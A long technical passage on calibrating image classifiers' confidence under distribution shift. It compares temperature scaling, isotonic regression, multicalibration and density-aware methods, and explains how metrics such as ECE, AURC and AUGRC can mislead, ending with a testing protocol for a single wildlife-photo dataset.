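Temperature scaling fits a single number, so a correction for noisy images also changes the scores of clean ones. Suppose a four-class classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on clean photographs and is right on 95% of them, but has a confidence of 0.7 on noisy ones and is right on 40%. If the three losing classes have equal logits, lowering 0.7 to 0.4 requires a temperature of 2.8, which also lowers 0.95 to 0.58. A temperature fitted to both kinds of photograph will be a compromise that is wrong for each.

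Isotonic regression can lower a score of 0.7 to 0.4 while leaving a score of 0.95 as it is. This fits Tomani and colleagues' results on unchanged ImageNet images, where temperature scaling fitted on noisy images had about the same ECE as no calibration, but isotonic regression did about as well as the standard calibrators.

Isotonic regression can give the noisy photographs lower confidence than the familiar ones only if their raw scores are lower. If both kinds scored 0.95 and were equally common, it would have to give them all 0.675. Isotonic regression also needs more data. The version the researchers used adjusts the probabilities of all the classes, which can change the predicted class, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially when the held-out set was small. They recommend it when the held-out set is large and familiar images matter most. A variant that keeps the predictions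 fixed is safer, but had a somewhat higher calibration error on mild shifts.

### A temperature for each group

Another way to address the limits of a single temperature is to fit several. Gong and colleagues collected labelled images in styles that the classifier hadn't trained on, then used k-means to cluster their features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. They fitted a temperature to each cluster and gave every test image the temperature of the nearest cluster. In a second version, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features, to extrapolate beyond the clusters.

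They compared both with a single temperature fitted on all the extra images. The table shows average ECE in percent on Office-Home and on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings.

| Temperature | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| One, from the training styles | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| One, from other styles | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest of 8 or 9 clusters | 6.98 | 6.44 |
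| Regression on the clusters | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| One, from the test style itself | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Most of the gain came from having other styles in the calibration data. Clustering that data lowered ECE by another 1.4 percentage points on DomainNet but raised it slightly on Office-Home. The regression was unreliable, which is unsurprising with hundreds of features and only eight or nine clusters to learn from. The methods did worse on the most and least realistic styles than on those in between, such as art and sketches, for which the calibration data includes both more and less realistic images.

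Their theory helps to explain this. Let $w$ be the weights that would turn the calibration data into the test data, and let $L$ be the calibration loss. The expected loss changes between the two by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-w)^2\bigr]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L^2\bigr]}$$

where both averages are over the calibration data. For the move from 50% to 90% wood, the first average is 0.64. Within either habitat the density hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and the bound is zero. A temperature fitted to one habitat therefore stays right for it.

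Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, also predict a temperature from the features, but learn from individual images instead of cluster averages. They fit a temperature to each recorded domain, assign it to every image in that domain, and train a linear regression to predict these temperatures from the images' features. The regression then gives each new image its own temperature, even if the image's domain is unknown.

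On microscope images of cells from 14 unseen experimental batches, the average ECE of one network was 26.2% without calibration, 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The calibration data came from only four batches. On corrupted ImageNet images, the figures were 6.9%, 5.7% and 4.6%, but this test was easier because the calibration data contained the weakest and strongest versions of each corruption and the test data contained those in between. On photographs of landmarks, the gain over a single temperature was only one percentage point. Predicted temperatures did slightly worse than a single temperature on some domains and much better where a single temperature failed badly.

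### When clusters of one dataset replace the domains

Yu, Bates and colleagues leave datasets without domain records to future work. A developer with one dataset could use clusters in place of domains, but the gain would probably be smaller.

Gong and colleagues fitted temperatures on image styles that the classifier had not been trained on, so the temperatures reflected its behaviour on unfamiliar images. Clusters of a random held-out set contain the same kinds of image as the training data. Temperatures fitted on them correct for differences between familiar conditions, such as meadow and wood, but give little indication of how overconfident the classifier is on anything new. To imitate the original experiments, the developer would have to retrain the classifier with whole clusters left out.

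Features from the second-to-last layer also tend to group images by class, as the semantic embeddings discussed earlier do. The temperatures may then correct for differences between species when the expected change is in lighting. Clustering by style statistics should work better in that case, although neither paper tried it.

Every input has a nearest cluster, even an infrared photograph that resembles none of the clusters. The linear regression, by contrast, can predict a temperature outside any sensible range. Far from the data, it can even predict a negative temperature, which would reverse the order of the classes. A developer should limit the prediction to the range of the fitted temperatures.

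### Scores calibrated within every group survive remixing

Group-wise calibration does have one firm guarantee. Let S be the score, C the correctness label and G the group. Suppose the scores are calibrated within every group, so that

$$P(C=1 \mid S=s,\,G=g) = s$$

for every group and every score that occurs in it. Now let Q be a new distribution in which the groups have different shares but each group is unchanged inside. By the law of total probability,

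$$Q(C=1 \mid S=s) = \sum_g Q(G=g \mid S=s)\,P(C=1 \mid S=s,\,G=g) = s\sum_g Q(G=g \mid S=s) = s$$

because the shares of the groups at any score add up to one. The scores are therefore calibrated under every mixture, and the developer doesn't need to know which one is coming.

Real scores are only roughly calibrated, but the guarantee weakens gradually. In each bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence in the mixture is a weighted average of the groups' gaps. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another, so the average can't be larger in size than the average of the separate sizes. Adding up the bins gives

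$$\text{ECE}_Q \le \sum_g Q(G=g)\,\text{ECE}_g \le \max_g \text{ECE}_g$$

So if every group has an ECE of at most 0.05, any mixture of those groups does too, apart from sampling error. A low overall ECE doesn't limit the ECE of other mixtures, as the meadow and wood example showed.

The proof no longer applies when the mix of inputs within a group changes. Suppose the classifier is right on 50% of wood photographs taken at dawn and 80% of those taken at noon. A score of 0.65 for all of them is calibrated while the two times are equally common, but it is too high once most photographs come from dawn. The developer can split the group by time of day, but each split leaves fewer errors per group for fitting. If the classifier gets 8% of 2,000 held-out photographs wrong, there are 160 errors. Dividing them among six clusters gives about 27 each, which may be enough to fit one temperature per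 cluster, but checking calibration at five score levels in each cluster leaves about five errors per check.

A group that is missing from the data isn't covered, and neither is a concept shift, which changes the correctness labels inside a group. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) extends the idea to some concept shifts by defining groups by their labels as well as their inputs. The developer still has to choose groups that reflect how the relation between inputs and labels might change, so an unforeseen redefinition of "wildcat" would remain a problem.

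There is also some evidence that models calibrated in every known group do better on new groups. Wald, Feder and Greenfeld (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in several domains doesn't rely on spurious correlations. For example, if a meadow background is strongly associated with deer in one reserve and weakly in another, a classifier that relies on the background will tend to be underconfident in the first or overconfident in the second. Training or adjusting models for calibration across recorded domains improved their performance on unseen domains in four collections with natural shifts.

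### Overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of a collection of groups, even when the groups overlap. For example, one photograph can belong to "wood", "night" and "old camera". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect groups of people from biased predictions. The paper showed that for any collection of sufficiently large groups, a multicalibrated predictor exists that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

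The usual algorithm finds a group whose scores are wrong and corrects them. If wood photographs with a score of 0.8 have an accuracy of 65%, it lowers those scores by 0.15. This correction may introduce errors in the scores for night photographs, so the algorithm keeps checking and correcting groups until no group's scores are off by more than a chosen tolerance.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this to shifts in the inputs. They replace the groups with a collection of weighting functions c and require the score p(X) to satisfy

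$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(X)\,(Y - p(X))\bigr]\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for each of them. Here Y can be any outcome between 0 and 1, so a correctness label fits. If the weights $w = q/p_X$ that turn the old inputs, with density $p_X$, into the new ones are among these functions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[Y - p(X)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)\,(Y - p(X))\bigr]$$

is at most α in size. The average score on the new inputs is then within α of the true accuracy, whichever of the anticipated shifts occurs. If the true weights aren't in the collection, the error can grow by at most their average distance from the closest weights that are. Kim and colleagues call this universal adaptability. It replaces a separate reweighting for each new population with one predictor fitted in advance.

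The condition, often called multiaccuracy, is a weaker version of multicalibration that only guarantees correct averages. If the classifier is 65% accurate on each half of the wood photographs, scores of 0.8 for one half and 0.5 for the other have the right average, but both scores are wrong. A correct average is enough for estimating the classifier's accuracy on unlabelled photographs, but not for a ranger who acts on a single score. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to shifted inputs. *HappyMap* (2023) stresses that universal adaptability assumes a covariate shift.

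Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration by using one American health survey to estimate the share of people in another who died within 15 years. The death rate was higher in the first survey (27.7%) than in the second (17.6%) because the first included more old people. A random forest trained on the first survey was off by 1.1 percentage points on the second, and by 0.5 points after multicalibration. Reweighting the first survey to match the second gave an error of 2.4 points. Multicalibration reduced the forest's error from 6.0 to 1.8 points for people aged 18 to 24, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for those over 75.

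How well multicalibration works under shift depends on the functions it uses to search for errors. In a test on voting data with artificial shifts, a version that used decision trees worked well when a tree had generated the shift and badly when a logistic model had. Multicalibration also needs its own data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a multicalibration step. A developer with few errors should probably start with simple calibration and check it in each group.

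### Using the distance from the training data

Density-aware calibration (DAC) avoids groups altogether and raises the temperature for inputs that are far from the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, pass each image through the classifier and record its features at several layers. At each layer l, they find the distance $s_l$ to the k-th nearest training image, with k between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The image's temperature is

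$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\,s_l$$

The method fits its weights on ordinary held-out images by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. The layer weights must be positive, so a larger distance always gives a higher temperature. Another calibrator can then adjust the result.

Suppose there is one layer, with $w_0$ = 1 and $w_1$ = 2, and two photographs have the same logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0. The photograph at a distance of 0.1 has a temperature of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.80, while the one at a distance of 0.6 has a temperature of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.57.

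DAC needs no shifted images, which makes it attractive when only one dataset is available. But it assumes that a trend among familiar images continues far beyond them. For example, if predictions on held-out photographs become less reliable as distance grows from 0.1 to 0.3, DAC extends the same linear trend to 0.6.

On artificially corrupted images, adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered the mean ECE of all twelve classifiers. The improvement ranged from 0.02 percentage points to 5 points, for a CIFAR-100 classifier whose ECE fell from 11.5% to 6.5%. With other calibrators, adding DAC occasionally raised ECE, in one case from 11.0% to 15.0%. DAC's weights favoured a few hidden layers and never the logits, which are all that most calibrators use. This suggests that the hidden layers contain useful information about how unfamiliar an image is.

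### Tests on natural shifts

Most of these results come from artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibrators on eight tasks with natural shifts:

| Task | What changes |
|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 | New subclasses of the known classes |
| iWildCam | New camera locations, with a different mix of animals |
| DomainNet | Photographs give way to drawings, paintings and clip art |
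| Breast density in mammograms | New scanners |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | New staining procedures |
| Chest X-rays and retina images | New scanners and patients, with a different rate of disease |

One study trained 420 classifiers, some from random weights in six network designs and others from large pretrained models such as CLIP. It used five losses for each kind and then applied up to ten calibrators.

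One of the calibrators came from *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024). It computes an image's energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, from the logits $z_k$, and this energy is low when the logits are large. It fits one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones, then sets each image's temperature from the heights of the two curves at that image's energy. The method had done very well on corrupted images, but unlike its competitors it used a small set of images unrelated to the task.

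Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair, so they gave the simple calibrators the same help. They added photographs of textures to the calibration set, equal to about a tenth of its original size, and labelled each with equal probabilities for all classes. They then fitted the temperature as usual.

Giving the calibrators extra, unrelated images of textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whichever loss the model was trained with. It worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Once every calibrator had the extra images, there were no significant differences between them, so the energy-based method's advantage came from the unrelated images. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent choice. Adding images suits a developer with one dataset particularly well, because the images need no real labels and can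 come from any public collection.

Suppose a four-class classifier gives every photograph logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and is right 90% of the time. The best temperature is 1.21, which makes the confidence 0.90. Adding a tenth as many texture images to the calibration data, with the same logits but a label of 0.25 for every class, lowers the average label for the predicted class to (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25)/1.1 = 0.84. The best temperature rises to 1.45 and the confidence falls to 0.84. If accuracy drops to 80% after a shift, the scores are then 4 percentage points too high instead of 10, but on familiar photographs they are 6 points too low instead of exactly right.

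In the example, the higher temperature gives a smaller average gap only if more than half of the photographs come from shifted conditions. More texture images would move the balance further. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off clearly on five of the eight tasks. The best number of texture images varied between tasks, and a tenth was a reasonable compromise for most of them.

DAC consistently helped on corrupted images, but its effects on the natural shifts were mixed. It helped substantially with new mammography scanners, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays. One possible reason for the difference is that noise and blur move an image away from the training data in feature space more reliably than a new staining procedure does.

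Classifiers that started from pretrained models were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, even when those trained from scratch used the energy-based calibrator. Once a post-hoc calibrator was in place, the special training losses made no consistent difference.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several classifiers, were also better calibrated under shift than single classifiers, regardless of the calibrator. Fitting a temperature to each of the three members before averaging worked best on shifted images, but fitting a single temperature after averaging worked better on familiar images.

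Adding texture images often made the ensembles worse under shift, probably because averaging already lowers confidence when the members disagree. If two members give "fox" 0.9 and the third gives "domestic cat" 0.9, the average for "fox" is about 0.61. Raising the members' temperatures as well can make the ensemble underconfident.

### Choosing a calibrator

1. Decide whether anyone will read the scores as probabilities. If the scores only rank photographs for checking, a single temperature will change very little and isn't worth fitting.
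2. Set aside two sets for comparing calibrators, one random and one made of whole clusters or recorded groups. Use neither for fitting. The random set shows the cost on familiar images. The other set is a fair test of new conditions only if the classifier hasn't trained on those groups.
3. Fit ordinary temperature scaling on the remaining held-out data as a baseline.
4. If the same groups will return in different proportions, compute ECE for each group. Where groups differ clearly, fit a temperature to each one that has enough errors, and merge the small ones.
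5. If new conditions are likely and there is one classifier, fit the temperature again with a tenth as many unrelated images. If the held-out set is large, also try isotonic regression on noisy copies. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test the noise method, so the developer has to compare the two directly.
6. If there are several classifiers, fit a temperature to each on ordinary images and then average their probabilities.
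7. Try DAC on top, but keep it only if it helps on the set of whole groups.
8. Compare the candidates by Brier score first and ECE second. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses this order because a constant score equal to the overall accuracy can have a very low ECE. Weight the two comparison sets by how often the developer expects shifted inputs.
9. Once labelled images from the new conditions are available, refit the temperature on them. In Gong and colleagues' Office-Home tests, about 500 to 900 such images brought the average ECE down to 3.9%, compared with 6.5% for their best method without them.

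## Testing confidence under distribution shift

After training and recalibration, a developer still has to test how well the confidence scores work on inputs that neither step used. Researchers use four main kinds of test, which differ in what they change and what they hold fixed.

### The usual tests

The most common test uses a random held-out part of the same dataset, so it covers only familiar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found in 2022 that, outside research on out-of-distribution detection, researchers tested confidence scores almost exclusively this way. Qu and colleagues' classification tests all do the same. They argue that the standard training and test images already differ somewhat, but their stronger evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from depth estimation.

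Corruption tests alter copies of ordinary test images by a known amount. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C add noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity. Foggy Cityscapes and Rainy Cityscapes add weather to street scenes at three levels. The content and labels of the images stay the same, so any change in the results must come from image quality. The levels show how quickly the scores get worse as severity increases. Roschewitz and colleagues report that most studies of calibration under shift rely on synthetic corruptions alone. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) still follows this practice, testing its image classifiers under shift on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

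A developer can also test on a second dataset with the same labels, as Qu and colleagues did when they trained on KITTI and tested on Cityscapes. The cameras, the places and sometimes the annotators' idea of each class change at once, so the test shows how much damage a real shift can do but not which change caused it. ImageNet has several such companion datasets. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images collected by repeating the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses both and two more, but few calibration studies test on real shifted versions of a benchmark, according to Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025).

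Collections of natural shifts, such as WILDS (which includes iWildCam and Camelyon17), hold out whole recorded sources, such as hospitals. The task stays the same and the shift is real. But a dataset may have only one or two held-out sources, and a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence about the next. These tests are also still much less common than tests on corrupted inputs.

### The 2019 benchmark

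In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of confidence methods under gradually increasing shift. They rotated and moved handwritten digits, applied 16 types of corruption at five levels to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and replaced a growing share of the categories in advertising data with random ones. At each level they plotted the spread of results over the corruption types, which made it easy to spot a method that failed on only a few types.

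Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling's ECE was low on ordinary images and mild corruptions, but rose sharply as the corruptions got stronger. On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no calibration.

Ensembles of separately trained networks did best on most tests, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because a single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or strong shifts.

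MNIST was the exception. Variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single one, was the best method there under strong shift. But it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger datasets. A developer who picked a method by testing on MNIST would therefore have made a bad choice for ImageNet.

### Newer vision models

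Hekler and colleagues repeated this kind of test with three older networks and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), using 19 types of corruption at five levels. The older networks became more overconfident with more corruption, as in 2019. The newer ones were underconfident on uncorrupted ImageNet images, and their ECE fell as the corruption increased.

On ordinary images, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. On ImageNet-V2, without recalibration, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

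ECE falls because the classifier's initial underconfidence offsets the usual tendency of confidence to fall less than accuracy under shift. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 86% of familiar photographs but gives each a confidence of 0.77. On blurred photographs, its accuracy falls by 16 percentage points to 70% and its confidence by only 7 points to 0.70, so the two happen to match. The temperature that corrects 0.77 to 0.86 on familiar photographs would raise 0.70 to 0.78 on blurred ones, 8 percentage points too high.

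This is probably why recalibration did harm in some of these tests, as it did on Office-Home. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The other three calibrators that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised it at those levels. Recalibration raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift. It still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet and the older vision transformer on both datasets.

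A developer shouldn't assume that a new network will be underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the ImageNet result comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the networks' design. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) provides some support for this. A smaller ConvNeXt trained from scratch on Living17 was overconfident even on familiar kinds of animal, with 89.4% accuracy and 94.4% mean confidence.

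### Shifts that corruption tests miss

Su and colleagues tested whether a classifier's confidence falls on new subclasses of the classes it was trained on. On Living17, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on the training subclasses to 56.8% on new ones, but its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. On four of their five datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points across all the networks they tried. Recalibrating on the training subclasses reduced the difference in expected calibration error between training and new subclasses but didn't eliminate it.

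They then corrupted the familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had on the new subclasses. On Living17, this lowered confidence by 19.0 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the new subclasses. Corruption lowered confidence more on all four datasets where they made the comparison. A clear photograph of a fallow deer has none of the defects of a corrupted image, so a classifier trained only on red and roe deer may not become much less confident. A developer who tests only on corruptions may therefore overestimate how well the scores respond to unfamiliar inputs.

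Corruptions can also be harsher than a natural change. On iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, new species lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points, and most corruptions lowered it by more than that even at the mildest severity level.

Results on clean images are a poor guide to which model will perform best under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated clouds and other disturbances. By the third severity level, the ranking on clean images barely predicted the ranking on disturbed ones. On two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, the ECE on clean images was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose networks. Under clouds at the third severity level, it rose to 0.44 and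 0.25 respectively.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles offset the damage. A Gaussian process, which bases its uncertainty on similarity to the training data, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers that presented models for such images and found that none reported calibration, and that those using the word meant sensor adjustment.

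### How the measures mislead

Pooling results across the severity levels of a shift can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of mildly and badly blurred photographs, and an estimator gives every one a confidence of 0.7. If the classifier is right on 90% of the mildly blurred photographs and 50% of the badly blurred ones, the pooled ECE is 0, although the scores are 20 points too low at the first level and 20 points too high at the second. Averaging the two levels' ECEs gives 0.2, which avoids the cancellation but still doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low at each level. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports results for each severity instead of an overall figure.

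AUPR-Error rises with the error rate even if the estimator gets no better. For random scores it equals the error rate, so a shift that raises the error rate from 7% to 30% also raises AUPR-Error from 0.07 to 0.30. The same happens with an estimator that is better than random. Suppose it gives a low score to 60% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, and a high score to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.75 at any error rate, but its AUPR-Error is 0.21 when 7% of predictions are wrong and 0.55 when 30% are.

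AUROC doesn't measure calibration, and it depends on how easy the errors are to detect. Suppose the classifier makes ten errors that get the same score as the correct predictions, so the AUROC is 0.5. A shift then adds 30 errors on nearly black photographs, which all score lower than every correct prediction. The AUROC rises to (10 × 0.5 + 30 × 1)/40 = 0.875, even though the classifier has got worse and the estimator still can't distinguish the original ten errors from correct predictions.

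For depth models, AUSE grows with the size of the errors, so it would double if fog doubled every error and left the estimator's ranking unchanged. In the tests that Qu and colleagues label as fog, their method's AUROC rose slightly from the lightest level to the heaviest, from 0.934 to 0.938. AUSE based on squared errors got worse, from 0.73 to 0.93, while AUSE based on relative errors improved from 0.63 to 0.58. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make the fog look harmful or harmless, depending on which was chosen.

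Small test sets make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated estimator has a true accuracy of about 80% in each of ten bins, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.07 with 20 photographs per bin, and 0.007 with 2,000. ECE would therefore tend to be higher on 200 shifted photographs than on 20,000 familiar ones even if calibration had not changed. The developer can correct for this by repeatedly drawing 200 of the familiar photographs and comparing their ECE with that of the shifted ones. Corrupted copies don't solve the problem, because 75 versions of 200 photographs still contain only 200 different scenes. The error bars should come from resampling the scenes, keeping all the copies of each together.

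Rounding can make the simplest baseline, the highest class probability, look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer stores a probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1, which leaves many very confident predictions tied. When Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at 64-bit precision, the baseline's AUROC rose from 85.85% to 94.90%. A new method that beats the 32-bit baseline may therefore not beat the same baseline at 64-bit precision.

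Using the test conditions during development can also distort results. If a developer tries ten settings and reports the best result on the shifted test set, that result tends to overstate performance. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this by choosing their training settings based on results from familiar data. Fitting a calibrator on noisy images and then testing it on similar noise also gives it an unfair advantage. Hekler and colleagues removed the corrupted copies of every image they had used for calibration, so that the calibrator wasn't tested on the same scenes.

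*VLAConf* (2026), which estimates whether a robot will complete its task, explicitly uses labels from the shifted data. It fits a simple calibrator on part of each shifted set and tests on the rest. The results therefore show how well the scores work once labels from the new conditions are available, not how well they work before then.

The size of a drop can also mislead. An estimator that gives every photograph the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 before and after any shift, so it never gets worse. Navarro and colleagues found the same problem when predicting how road users move. On their test with the most irrelevant road users, a naive model given neither the map nor the other road users scored 0.954 for stability, where 1 means no change from a random split. Wayformer scored only 0.917, although its errors were about a third as large as the naive model's. They therefore compare each model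 both with itself on a random split and with the naive model.

### Selective prediction

Accepting the high-scoring predictions and passing the rest to a person is called selective prediction. The share of predictions the system accepts is its coverage, and the error rate among the accepted ones is its selective risk. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes the risk for any loss $\ell$ as

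$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]}$$

where $g$ is 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones. The bottom of the fraction is the coverage. Lowering the threshold one prediction at a time and plotting the risk against the coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If several predictions tie, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the risk expected from accepting them in random order, so that the order of the files can't affect the result.

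Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because some confidence methods also change the classifier, so each has different errors to detect. A method that makes the classifier less accurate can raise its AUROC if the added errors are easy to detect. As an example, they compared ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout improved the classifier's accuracy and had the better (lower) AURC on both (0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100).

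*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, 2024) showed that AURC is also seriously flawed, because it gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. The paper proposed the generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, not just the accepted ones. The area under its curve is called AUGRC.

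Suppose two systems each rank ten photographs from most to least confident. System A makes two errors, on the photographs it ranked first and tenth. System B makes three, on those it ranked fourth, fifth and sixth.

| Photographs accepted | Selective risk, A | Generalised risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalised risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
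| 6 | 17% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean over all ten steps | 30% | 11% | 26% | 18% |

System A is more accurate than B and has a higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but B has the better AURC. A's most confident prediction is wrong, and in AURC that error counts fully at the first step, half at the second, a third at the third and so on. It alone contributes 29 of the 30 percentage points in A's AURC. In the generalised risk, the error counts the same at every step, and A scores better than B.

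For a large number of predictions with accuracy $a$, the new measure is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers it. (For system A the formula gives 0.10; the table's 0.11 is slightly higher because there are only ten steps.)

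When Traub and colleagues re-ran the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues with AUGRC instead of AURC, the three best of 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and worse ranking. The other method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones accounted for most of the penalty to its AURC. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

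AURC can still favor the better system for a particular use. A reserve that accepts only the most confident 30% of predictions would do better with system B, which makes no errors among them. Someone who already knows the coverage they need should compare the selective risk at that coverage. AUGRC is the better choice for comparing methods in general, and some applied work now reports both AURC and AUGRC, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

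AURC rises much more under some natural shifts than others. For a convolutional network that used the highest class probability as its confidence score, Jaeger and colleagues report that AURC rose from 0.008 to 0.175 on new subclasses of ImageNet classes and from 0.010 to 0.143 at a new hospital, but only from 0.062 to 0.070 on new wildlife cameras. On Su and colleagues' new subclasses, AURC was 2.3 to 18 times as high as on familiar ones. Recalibration can do little to reduce these increases. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling improved ECE on CIFAR-100 but brought the classifier no closer to a perfect ranking of its errors.

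A threshold set on familiar data often fails too. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a threshold for retina photographs so that 95% of accepted predictions would be right. On test images from the same source, the system accepted 88% of cases and was right on 94.7% of them. On two outside collections, it accepted 67% and 59% of cases and was right on only 85.0% and 66.5% of those. The scores fell on the unfamiliar images, but not enough to meet the 95% target. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests under the heaviest cloud, the models accepted nearly every image, although their mean accuracy had dropped to 15%.

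### A protocol for one dataset

Suppose the reserve has 10,000 labelled photographs that form ten style clusters of 1,000 each, and nobody recorded which camera took them.

1. Before any training, set aside two whole clusters for the final test and one for development. The classifier, the estimator and the calibrator should never see the final clusters.
2. Divide the other seven clusters at random, for example 5,000 photographs for the classifier, 1,000 for the estimator and calibrator, and 1,000 for a familiar test set.
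3. Make corrupted copies of the familiar test set at several levels. Use different types of corruption from those used in training, calibration or development.
4. Choose all settings and thresholds on the development cluster and other development data, then freeze them.
5. Score the final clusters once, each separately. If there is enough computing time, repeat the whole procedure with other clusters in the final test and report the range.
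6. As a control for the smaller training set, repeat the training after removing 3,000 random photographs instead of three clusters.

The same figures are needed for the familiar test set, for each final cluster and for each type and level of corruption:

| Report | Together with |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and mean confidence | The difference between them, with its sign |
| ECE | The ECE of familiar samples of the same size |
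| Brier score | The score from giving every photograph the familiar accuracy |
| AUROC | The accuracy and the number of errors |
| AUPR-Error | The error rate |
| Coverage and selective risk at the frozen threshold | An interval for the risk |
| AUGRC | The AUGRC of random scores, which is half the error rate |

The confidence intervals for each cluster's selective risk can be wide. If a cluster has 100 accepted predictions and five are wrong, the selective risk is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide to show that the risk stays below 10%.

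The most important baseline is the highest class probability, computed at 64-bit precision, which Jaeger and colleagues found hard to beat. The developer should report it both uncalibrated and with ordinary temperature scaling, since either can be better under shift. Another baseline gives every photograph the same score, which shows what an estimator can achieve without distinguishing between them. An ensemble of five classifiers is worth adding if the reserve could run one. For a separate estimator such as ConfidNet, training the same network in the ordinary way shows whether a special training method helps.

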